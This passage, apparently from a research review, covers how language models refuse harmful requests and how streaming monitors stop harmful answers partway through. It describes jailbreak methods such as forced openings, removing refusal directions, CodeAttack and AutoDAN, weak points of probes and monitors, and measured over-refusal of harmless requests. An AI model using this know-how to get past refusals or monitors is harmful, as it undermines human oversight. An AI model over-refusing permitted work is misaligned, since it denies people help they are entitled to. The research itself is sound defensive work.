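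Experiments that remove a refusal direction give some evidence that refusal is less localised in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one direction from the template tokens after the request and another from all the tokens in the chain of thought, and the two were generally far from parallel. On 24 requests that all four models consistently refused, removing one direction raised the average score to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and the direction. The researchers consider the method less reliable here than in models that don't reason. Removing a direction also lowered most scores on harmless reasoning tests, and GPT-OSS-20B couldn't finish 40% of its chains without the template direction.

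However, removing the chain direction lowered that model's refusal rate on a wider set of 487 requests from 93.4% to 3.5%. Removing a single direction can evidently still prevent most refusals, though it does more damage to the model's other abilities.

### The first reasoning token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, looked for an even earlier turning point. They computed refusal directions from ordinary chat models and measured their strength in distilled reasoning models from the same families. The refusal signals were partly similar in both kinds of model as they processed harmful requests. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models.

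This drop probably doesn't mean the model has decided to comply. The two reasoning models that the researchers sampled began the vast majority of their chains with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. DeepSeek's Llama model also showed a noticeable drop on harmless requests. Chat models often begin a refusal with "I'm sorry" at that position, so a direction computed from them may give a low reading simply because the chain begins with "Okay" instead. Kwon's measurements were also sensitive to the word at a given position.

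Changing the start of the chain gives better evidence because it tests whether the start affects the answer. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers after this change.

| Placed at the start of the reasoning | DeepSeek's Qwen-7B | DeepSeek's Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| The single token "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| An eight-token sentence about safety | 24.6% | 10.5% |
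| The refusal direction, at the first token only | 15.0% | 7.4% |

The single token worked better than the full sentence in both models, so the benefit doesn't depend on a fuller instruction to deliberate. Yang and colleagues then trained a vector, called SafeToken, to use in the same position. It lowered the harmful answer rate to 4.8% in the Qwen model and 2.2% in the Llama model. A vector trained the same way but placed before the request didn't lower the rate.

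SafeToken also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 13.2% to 37.2% in the Qwen model and from 5.2% to 11.6% in the Llama model. Nearly a quarter of the jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak set still succeeded. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often change the model's judgement of the request before the reasoning starts, which a change at the first reasoning token can't repair.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, found a similar early effect in reasoning models that accept images. A separate safety model scored each reasoning step, and the software inserted a short reminder to think safely whenever the score was too low. Allowing reminders only in the first one to three steps was usually enough to make the rest of the output safe. The experiment varied how many early steps could receive a reminder, so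 it doesn't show that a late reminder would fail.

### Refusals lost before the answer

A model can also seem ready to refuse for most of its reasoning and then comply. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the model's reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and fell sharply at the last tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3's thinking version, showed little or no drop.

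Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. Suppressing about 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short so that the model answered at once also increased refusals, so something in the longer reasoning must have reduced them.

It is less clear that these models ever settled on refusing. The researchers trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it could have learned to detect harmfulness instead of refusal. A high score during the reasoning may mean only that the model still represented the request as harmful. If so, the attention heads would have stopped that representation from leading to a refusal, which is a slightly different failure from abandoning a decision to refuse.

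This ambiguity may also explain why Yin and colleagues found a strong signal until the end of the chain, while Yang and colleagues found a drop at the chain's first token in models from the same DeepSeek family. Yamaguchi and colleagues' resampling is a better guide to when the outcome settles, because it measures what the model goes on to do. By this measure, the outcome often settles in the first sentence for DeepSeek's Llama model. The collapse at the closing tokens may therefore be where an earlier decision takes effect, at least for the requests Yamaguchi and colleagues selected.

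Sometimes a model's written reasoning leads it to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained to reason on harmless tasks can reason their way into answering harmful requests without any attack. The training made the models more compliant in general, and their reasoning also lowered the perceived harmfulness of the request. A small amount of training on safety reasoning largely prevented this.

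A model can give a harmful answer after safe-looking reasoning, or refuse after harmful reasoning. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored reasoning and answers separately for 15 models and found both. GLM-Z1-9B, for instance, considered practical details of a poisoning before it refused to help, so anyone who could read its reasoning would have seen them. On average, the reasoning was more harmful than the answers in all 15 models, but always by less than 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 5.

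Such late recoveries seem uncommon. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tested models on 1,000 harmful requests and found that most frontier models rarely produced harmful reasoning. When they did, the answer usually became more harmful too.

### Deliberation or early commitment?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, present the strongest evidence that reasoning changes few refusal decisions. In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, a probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted the final outcome with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88%, where 50% is chance. Most of the signal appeared near the end of the request. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) likewise detected harmful intent in a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B before it wrote any reasoning.

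Ri and colleagues also cut reasoning chains at five points and sampled eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share that are refusals. This measure is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. It averaged below 0.2 after only 20% of the reasoning, which is about the value when 19 answers in 20 agree.

They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point, but this measure alone can't show this. A model that always refused when cut at 20% and always complied when cut at 80% would score 0 at both points.

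Their sentence-level test is more convincing. They looked for places where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, and sampled 100 answers before and after each switch. Only 15 to 34% of reasoning chains contained a switch, and 71 to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a switch did have an effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text implied, so some of the deliberation was real.

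These results seem to contradict the gradual change that Yamaguchi and colleagues found in GPT-OSS-20B. The choice of requests can explain much of the difference. If a model refuses the same request half the time, even a perfect reading of its state before the chain of thought can't predict whether it will refuse in a given answer. A probe can still be accurate overall when such requests are rare.

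Turning reasoning on also did little to improve the decisions. For each request, Ri and colleagues compared 32 answers with reasoning to 32 without. The majority outcome was the same for 70 to 97% of requests. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B generally refused more with reasoning, and the other three complied more.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which also covered Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, turning reasoning on changed the overall refusal rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. This gives no sign that reasoning makes these larger models much more or less cautious, although larger changes in opposite directions could have offset each other.

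For most requests, then, the model seems to decide early and keep that decision as it reasons. Reasoning models don't always commit early. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents working on a grid-based task changed their preferred action six times on average and typically committed around the middle of their reasoning. Models may deliberate less about refusal because many test requests are obviously harmful or obviously harmless, so an early decision is reasonable. The lack of improvement on both kinds of error is more worrying, because it suggests that the models also deliberate too little on the hard cases.

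Training can make models more cautious without fixing this. Ri and colleagues tested ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own safety reasoning. It reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. A newer method, *SAVeR$^2$*, rewards reasoning that identifies every key risk and contains nothing harmful. A judge scores only the text of the reasoning, so this reward alone can't ensure that the reasoning affects the answer.

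*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) instead trains models to make the safety decision before they start reasoning. This suits requests whose harm is already clear, and it keeps harmful material out of the chain of thought. It suits requests like OpenAI's encoded example less well, because the model has to reason to find out what the user wants.

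## Can a model refuse after it has begun to comply?

Chat models almost never refuse partway through an answer unless they have been trained to. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Youliang Yuan and colleagues (2024) made 800 attack attempts on each of two Llama 3 chat models. The 8-billion-parameter model refused within its first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the counts were 441 and 2. In the remaining attempts, over 300 per model, no refusal words appeared.

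A model can refuse partway through an answer only if it detects that the answer has become harmful, and if this outweighs its tendency to continue. Most methods use training to weaken that tendency. Any-Depth Alignment instead makes the model assess its own unfinished answer.

### Training on answers that turn into refusals

The most direct approach is to train the model on responses that begin to comply and then switch to a refusal. Qi and colleagues did this to counter the shallow alignment they had found.

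Their remedy, deep alignment, uses 256 triplets of a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. Half the time, the model learns to give the refusal straight after the request. Otherwise it learns to give the refusal after the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, with *k* chosen at random between 1 and 100. Training minimises

*α* · E[−log *p*(*r* | *x*, *h*_≤*k*)] + (1 − *α*) · E[−log *p*(*y′* | *x′*)],

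where *α* is 0.2 and the second term trains the model to keep giving its original answers *y′* to harmless requests *x′*. The loss covers only the refusal and not the harmful text before it, so the model doesn't learn to write that text.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, deep alignment lowered the success rate of forced openings from 42.1% to 2.8% for openings of 5 tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% for openings of 40 tokens. The model's general quality hardly changed. Deep alignment helped less against an attack that appends an optimised string to the request, lowering its success rate from 36.5% to 18.4%. The openings in this test were much shorter than the 100 tokens used in training, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a longer harmful passage.

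Youliang Yuan and colleagues' method, DeRTa, has a similar objective and adds a second one. At every position *t* of a harmful answer, the model also learns to predict the word "sorry":

−E[log *p*(*r* | *x*, *h*_<*k*)] − E[Σₜ log *p*("sorry" | *x*, *h*_<*t*)].

A 300-token harmful answer so trains the model on one complete refusal and on starting a refusal at 300 different points. The researchers used 3,000 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer, and 60,000 ordinary examples. Six attacks on Llama-3-70B succeeded 70.6% of the time on average after standard safety training, and 8.8% after this training.

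The second objective matters most when the harmful content appears late in the response. CodeAttack presents the request as code to complete, so the harmful part appears only as the model writes. Training on harmful beginnings alone left the attack's success rate about the same (86% before and 88% after), while training on "sorry" at every position lowered it to 28%. Combining the two lowered it to 21.5%.

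DeRTa also made the model refuse 64.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 18.8%. Adding 200 XSTest requests to the training data lowered this to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate to 13.2%. The remaining XSTest requests served as the test set, so the fix may work less well on other kinds of harmless requests.

Later work has extended this approach. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train the model on responses with short harmful beginnings while randomly removing the refusal direction at different layers and tokens. This trains the model to refuse even when an attack has suppressed its usual refusal signal. They report that attack success fell by about 95%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that its method suppressed late harmful tokens more strongly, and linked this to better resistance against forced openings.

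Fixed examples all share a weakness, which is that the mistakes in them aren't the model's own. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models to recover from mistakes they made themselves. A streaming classifier reads the chain of thought as the model writes it. When the classifier labels two tokens in a row unsafe, the software cuts the chain at the first unsafe token and stores the beginning. The model later has to continue from there, and it earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe and 0 otherwise. On harmless requests, it earns the reward only if it also doesn't refuse. New failures replace the oldest ones, so the stored beginnings change as the model improves. The paper reports that training on 3,000 requests made models more resistant to jailbreaks, especially unfamiliar ones.

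### Disrupting the harmful state

Circuit breakers don't teach the model to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead train it so that the internal states behind harmful text no longer arise. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare its activations *a* with the activations *a′* of the model in training, on two sets of text. For harmful text, the penalty is

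max(0, cos(*a*, *a′*)),

which is 0.8 when the cosine is 0.8 and disappears once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. For ordinary text, the penalty is the distance ‖*a* − *a′*‖, which keeps the model as it was. Training starts with all the weight on the first penalty and ends with equal weight on both.

When a model already refuses harmful requests, the researchers remove those requests from the training text and keep only the harmful answers. Otherwise, the model's activations may reflect refusal instead of the harmful writing that the method is supposed to disrupt. The researchers also add ordinary refusals to the text on which the model should stay unchanged.

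Forced openings succeeded 84.9% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B and 3.3% of the time after this training. Averaged over ten conditions, including one without an attack, the success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B. General ability hardly changed, but Llama's over-refusal rate on a sample of real conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. In one example with a forced opening, the activations changed sharply while the model was still processing the forced words.

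Circuit breakers stop the harmful answer, but Xie and colleagues note that they tend to produce gibberish instead of a clear refusal. Zou and colleagues suggest that a probe could detect the model's disrupted state so that the software can stop the answer and show a message.

### Taking back what has been written

In the methods described so far, anything the model wrote before changing course stays in the answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, instead gave models a special reset token. When the model produces this token, the software removes everything before it from the answer, and the model starts again. The removed text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer second answer.

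Training has two stages. The model first sees a request followed by the beginning of an unsafe answer, and learns to write the reset token and then a safe answer. A safety classifier selects beginnings that are already recognisably unsafe. The model then trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

| Situation | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The answer starts unsafely | Unsafe start, reset, safe answer | The complete unsafe answer |
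| The answer starts safely | The complete safe answer | Safe start, reset, unsafe answer |

The researchers used 1,367 safety pairs and 12,260 pairs of ordinary answers. Llama-3-8B trained to reset gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful requests, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. The first stage alone achieved little because the model almost never used the reset token. After the second stage, it reset on 49.9% of the requests, far above the comparison model's 5.2% rate of unsafe answers, so many resets were probably unnecessary. The resets delayed the first usable word by about a second on average. Slightly lowering the reset token's score removed most of the delay with little loss of safety.

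Resets worked best against forced openings, cutting their success rate in Llama from 85.0% to 2.6%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues also designed an attack that keeps the model from producing the reset token at any position. It succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% without resets. AutoDAN, an existing attack that rewrites requests into long ones that look unlike anything in the training data, succeeded more often, at 37.0%.

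Starting again is wasteful when a long answer contains one offensive sentence. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, therefore train the model to replace only the offending passage. A Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters wrote 128,000 questions and answers in which the answer turns harmful at some point, along with a safe replacement for each harmful passage. Training maximises

log *p*(backtrack, *y*⁻, replace, *y*⁺, … | *x*, answer so far),

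where "backtrack" and "replace" are special tokens, *y*⁻ is an exact copy of the harmful passage and *y*⁺ is its replacement. The software can then swap one for the other. There are separate tokens for different policies, such as toxicity and bias, so an operator can make some corrections more likely than others. On harmful requests with forced openings, four Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models gave unsafe continuations 61.0 to 77.0% of the time. With BSAFE, this fell to between 5.0 and 6.3%.

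Several of the BSAFE researchers published a direct successor in 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues). They found that BSAFE's training data lowered the quality of ordinary answers. A judge preferred the BSAFE model to a standard chat model only 28.2% of the time. Their new data inserts a harmful passage into a good answer, so the right continuation is already known. This raised the figure to 49.4%. The new model also no longer copies out the harmful passage, but gives the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, then continues from there.

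A further stage of reinforcement learning uses a second model as a critic. The reward is 1 for an answer with no violation, 1 for a good correction, −0.2 for a failed correction, −0.5 for an unnecessary deletion, and −1 for an answer with an uncorrected violation. Because a good correction is rewarded as much as having no violation, this scheme does little to discourage harmful passages in the first place. The researchers also add a penalty for repeating violations from the training data.

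They then tested an attack that places harmful text in the middle of an answer. It succeeded 68 to 81% of the time against standard chat models, 13 to 18% against models with circuit breakers, and 3 to 7% against models trained with the full method. With the new training data alone, the attack succeeded 3 to 6% of the time, so reinforcement learning did not reduce its success any further on this test.

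### Making the model reassess its answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead inserts the assistant header, the marker that opens the model's turn, again partway through the answer. When chat models refuse, they usually do so just after this header, so repeating it makes a refusal a normal continuation where it would otherwise be an odd one in the middle of a sentence.

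The method has two versions. In the generative version, the software copies the unfinished answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original answer continues. In the probe version, a linear probe reads the activations at one of the header's tokens, without the model writing anything after the header, and the software stops the answer if the probe detects harm. Both versions reuse the stored computation for the answer so far, and a probe check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is.

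For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens, and used the beginnings of these answers as forced openings. Openings of just 25 tokens lowered the refusal rates of ordinary chat models from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens, but with the generative version it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. AdvBench and HEx-PHI contain harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless ones.

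| Method | AdvBench refused | HEx-PHI refused | XSTest wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4% | 1.3% | – |
| Deep alignment | 58.1% | 47.0% | – |
| Asking the model if its answer is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 95.6% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, generative | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

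Deep alignment evidently carries over only partly to passages longer than those in its training. It is also fragile, since 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions cut the deeply aligned Gemma's refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. The probe version still stopped over 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 such steps.

Gemma refused 14.0% of the XSTest requests with no check running, so the false flags in the table don't give the total rate of over-refusal. The probe also made few mistakes on ordinary tasks. Its highest false-flag rate was 1.8%, on a set of reasoning problems, whereas Llama Guard 4 flagged 13.2% of the questions in a general knowledge test.

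The probe may have scored near-perfectly partly because it learned to recognise one model's style, since its harmful training examples also came from a jailbroken GPT model while the harmless ones came from other sources. A separate test, in which jailbreaks led Gemma to write the harmful answers itself, is better evidence. The probe version cut average attack success in that test from over 50% to 2%, and it is very unlikely to have done so by recognising another model's style.

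The generative version depends more on the model's safety training than the probe does. It worked less well on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, where the probe still stopped nearly every harmful answer.

### Why the header gives a clearer signal

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues compared probes on the inserted header with probes on the last token the model had written. The header probes were over 99.5% accurate and did better than the last-token probes in every model family. In Llama-3.1-8B, as answers grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to tell apart at the header but harder at the last written token.

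This difference makes sense because the last written token might be a comma, a number or half a word, and its activations mostly serve to predict the next token. Kwon's readings of harm also varied with the word. The header is always the same, so its activations vary mostly with the preceding text, which the model can access through attention. Safety training has also repeatedly taught the model to choose between refusing and answering at the header. An inserted newline, which has no such role, gave a much weaker signal than any of the header tokens.

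In one harmful answer from Gemma-2, features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout, then became active at the inserted header. This is only one example, and the tool used to find the features came from the base version of the model.

Zou and colleagues found that probes that read every token as the model writes can work well, although the results above seem to count against them. Several providers use such probes in deployed systems. Zou and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary answer tokens and stopped the answer as soon as any token looked harmful. In Mistral-7B, average attack success over five conditions fell from 80.6% to 19.0% with a linear probe and to 14.3% with a small neural network. The attacks weren't designed to evade the probes, which would probably do worse against attacks that were.

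Weak signals from many tokens can add up to a strong one. Suppose that harmful tokens score 1 point higher than harmless ones on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A single token is then weak evidence. The average of 100 tokens would have a standard deviation of only 0.2 if their errors were independent, and the 1-point gap would be easy to see. Real errors are correlated, so the gain is smaller, but production probes can combine many readings in this way. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' comparison shows that the header is the better place for a single reading, but not that a header check would beat a well-designed probe on all the tokens. Such a probe also doesn't have to wait for the next checkpoint.

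### Late refusals and planned partial answers

A model may plan from the start to give some information and withhold the rest, though the answer can look like a late refusal. OpenAI has trained its models to give such partial answers since GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. That approach works poorly for questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses.

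Their example is a technical question about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had the earlier training, answered in full when the question was worded neutrally and refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. When given the neutral version, GPT-5 declined to provide the specifications, then pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

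Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each final answer then receives a score for safety *s* and a score for helpfulness *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* · *s*.

Suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores *h* = 1 for helpfulness and *s* = 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores *h* = 0.2 and *s* = 1, and a careful partial answer scores *h* = 0.7 and *s* = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.7, so the model learns to prefer the partial answer. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative, so a refusal that offers either can also score well.

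OpenAI compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both good and bad uses and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Its mistakes were also less severe.

In the published GPT-5 example, the model decides in its chain of thought which details to leave out before it begins the answer, so nothing changes partway through. Resampling could test this in other cases. Nearly every continuation from the first sentence should leave out the dangerous details if the model had planned a partial answer, while many continuations from an early point should include them if the refusal came late. Counting refusal phrases can't distinguish these cases, and would also misclassify GPT-5's answer, which opens with an apology and then helps.

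*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives. Its own method acts on activations while the model runs, and aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### What the user has already read

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to write 200 tokens before it refuses. At Anthropic's figure of 3.5 characters per token, that is about 700 characters, or a long paragraph. If the service streams the answer without delay, the user has read all of it by the time the model refuses. The harm depends on where in the text the dangerous part began.

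A service can limit the damage by holding back the most recent tokens. If the model refuses after *n* tokens, the first *s* of them are harmless, and the service holds back the last *b*, then the user has read max(0, *n* − *b* − *s*) harmful tokens. With *n* = 200, this gives:

| Tokens held back | Tokens the user has read | Harmful ones, if harm begins after 60 tokens | Harmful ones, if harm begins after 180 tokens |
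|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 140 | 20 |
| 50 | 150 | 90 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The buffer has to be at least as long as the gap between the start of the harm and the refusal. Few studies report this gap. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, for instance, count an attack as stopped if any check during the answer triggers a refusal, however much the model has already written. DeRTa's developers, however, recounted their results, treating any answer with a harmful step as a failure, and found that the model almost always refused before giving one, so a refusal that comes late in the text can still come before any harmful content.

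The methods differ in how much text the service needs to buffer, or hold back from the user. Deep alignment, DeRTa and circuit breakers don't remove anything, so without a buffer the user keeps whatever the model wrote before it stopped complying. A reset removes the whole answer so far, so the service has to hold all of it back until a reset is no longer likely. Erasing text from the screen afterwards doesn't help if the user has copied it. The successor to BSAFE needs a smaller buffer, but if the model deletes 80 tokens and the service holds back only 50, the user has already seen the first 30 of them. With Any-Depth Alignment, the service can hold back each block of text until the next check has passed. If the checks come every 100 tokens, the user waits for up to 100 tokens.

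Tests with forced openings measure only whether the model can stop. They can't measure disclosure, because the attacker wrote the opening and already knows what it contains. A model that recovers during a hidden chain of thought, as in *Self-ReSET*, also reveals nothing to the user. Disclosure is difficult to prevent in an ordinary jailbreak where the model gives the most dangerous details first and begins to refuse only near the end. A buffer would then have to hold back almost the whole answer to help.

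## Can an outside monitor stop an answer while it is being written?

A provider can run a streaming classifier alongside the model to stop a harmful answer partway through, rather than relying only on the model to stop itself. Training such a classifier is difficult because most safety datasets label whole answers, while the classifier has to judge unfinished ones. A harmful answer may begin with harmless words, and Kavumba and colleagues point out that if developers labeled every partial version of it as harmful, the classifier would learn that "I" and "The" are unsafe. An alarming word can also mislead the classifier. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, describe one that stops an answer at the word "overdose" even though the answer is about preventing overdoses.

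A monitor trained only on finished answers can raise many false alarms when it checks an answer as it is being written. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on their own dataset. It reached an F1 of 95.3 on finished answers, but when they ran it after every sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the safe answers at least once.

### Finding the token where harm begins

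Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of the same classifier, has two small classification heads on top of a Qwen3 model. One classifies the request at its last token, and the other classifies the answer after each new token. Each outputs one of Qwen3Guard's three labels and a category of harm.

The streaming version reads each token once, while the ordinary version would have to reread the answer so far at every check. For a 320-token answer checked every 32 tokens, the ordinary version would read 1,760 tokens instead of 320, and the gap widens as answers get longer.

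To train the second head, the Qwen Team had to find the token at which each harmful answer becomes harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two tests for each token. In the first, several language models continue the answer from that token, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard judges the results. The test marks the token as unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations are judged unsafe or controversial. This test alone would often place the start of the harm too early, because some models produce harmful continuations whatever the last token was. In the second test, a large Qwen model judges only the text so far. Harm begins at the first token that both tests mark as unsafe. That token and all later ones get the whole answer's label, and earlier ones count as safe.

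The classifier stops the answer only after it flags two tokens in a row. When classifying answers on English benchmarks, the streaming versions scored about 2 to 3 F1 points lower than the versions that read the full text.

The team also tested when the classifier flags harm, using 813 answers in which human annotators had marked the first harmful sentence. The classifier's first flag fell inside that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Reasoning text was harder for the classifier, which detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of the 569 samples that included a chain of thought.

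### Forecasting the rest of the answer

Kavumba and colleagues' classifier, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. For a request *x* and an answer so far *y*_≤*t*, its training target is

*V* = E[harm(*x*, *y*_≤*t* + continuation)],

the average harm score over possible continuations. The researchers approximated it with 16 continuations, four each from four Llama and Qwen models, and scored them with the ordinary Qwen3Guard. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. The words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no instructions yet, but they get a high target because most continuations would. The word "The" usually gets a low one, even if the answer it came from was harmful.

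Both methods sample continuations, so they are more alike than the title *Predict, Don't React* suggests. The main difference is Qwen's second test, which excludes text that only foreshadows harm. StreamGuard can flag such text and so stop an answer earlier, but some of the answers it stops would have been harmless.

On the same 813 answers, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard stopped 92.6% by the end of the marked sentence and 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode stopped 89.9% by the end of that sentence and 2.2% later, and missed 7.9%. On a separate set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, the two had almost the same false-alarm rate (4.5% and 4.6%).

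A developer can easily gain speed by accepting more false alarms. When the researchers used the most harmful continuation as the target instead of the average, timely stops rose to 95.1% and false alarms to 6.8%. Using the least harmful continuation lowered them to 82.5% and 4.1%.

StreamGuard's forecast also depends on which models write the continuations it is trained on. It stopped 93.8% of the answers in time when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all the continuations, and 85.9% when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did. A provider whose own model often recovers from a bad start might therefore want to train the monitor on that model's continuations, because forecasts based on other models could be too pessimistic.

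### Waiting for complete sentences

SentGuard, a 4-billion-parameter classifier, checks an answer only at the end of each sentence. Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable judgment. Their training set contains 62,000 full and partial conversations, with labels for both the reasoning and the answer. For harmful answers, they sampled more of the partial versions from around the first harmful sentence.

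Training on the partial conversations raised the share of harmful answers that SentGuard caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7% on the WildGuardTest benchmark. Versions built on models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters scored within a percentage point of each other on the researchers' own test set. These results are good evidence that a lack of suitable training labels limits these classifiers more than a lack of model capacity does.

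The researchers' case against token-level verdicts is weaker. On all five of their benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which judges each token, flagged fewer safe answers than the ordinary Qwen3Guard, which judged whole sentences. Suitable training seems to matter more than how much text the monitor judges at a time.

### Doing without labels for each token

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, argue that an ordinary classifier must already build up evidence of harm as it reads, so a streaming monitor only has to extract it. They use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of the ordinary Qwen3Guard into simpler features. For each labelled answer, they record the highest value that each feature reaches at any token. A feature *j* then gets the score

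*sⱼ* = (*μ*_unsafe − *μ*_safe) / (*σ*_unsafe + *σ*_safe),

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of those highest values. If a feature averages 6 in unsafe answers and 2 in safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, its score is 2. The researchers typically keep the 32 best features. While a model writes, the software multiplies each feature's current value by its score, adds up the results, and stops the answer if the total is too high.

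Across three benchmarks of model answers, NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3, compared with 75.7 for the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model. The whole advantage comes from SafeRLHF, where they scored 88.8 and 61.7. On the other two benchmarks, NExT-Guard averaged 82.1 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 82.7. Matching a classifier that needed expensive token labels is useful, but it doesn't show that NExT-Guard detects harm better.

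To test the timing of flags, researchers had annotators mark the harmful tokens in 300 answers. The positions of NExT-Guard's first flags were distributed nearly the same way as those of the first harmful tokens, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and another classifier trained on token labels tended to flag too early. However, the distributions could match even if many of NExT-Guard's flags came too early and others too late. The researchers also chose answers in which the harmful part was easy to locate.

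*PGuard* (2026), a newer system from Alibaba, takes a middle course by labelling segments of an answer. It reads the activations of the model writing the answer, so it isn't fully separate from that model. It slows a 122-billion-parameter model by only 0.8 to 2.3%.

### What counts as "in time"

The published timing results are hard to compare because each group defines a timely stop differently. Kavumba and colleagues count any stop up to the end of the first harmful sentence as timely, even one that comes before the harm. Fang and colleagues treat a stop before the harm as a mistake. Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the answer, wherever the harm begins.

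The table shows how much this matters. The figures are averages across the five benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used, and "missed" means that the classifier hadn't flagged the harmful answer within six sentences.

| Classifier | Harmful test answers | Limit for a timely stop | Stopped in time | Missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 813 from the Qwen Team | End of first harmful sentence | 89.9% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
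| StreamGuard, 8B | 813 from the Qwen Team | End of first harmful sentence | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | Five benchmarks | Second sentence of the answer | 69.6% | 12.0% | 9.3% |
| SentGuard, 4B | Five benchmarks | Second sentence of the answer | 90.5% | 2.6% | 7.4% |

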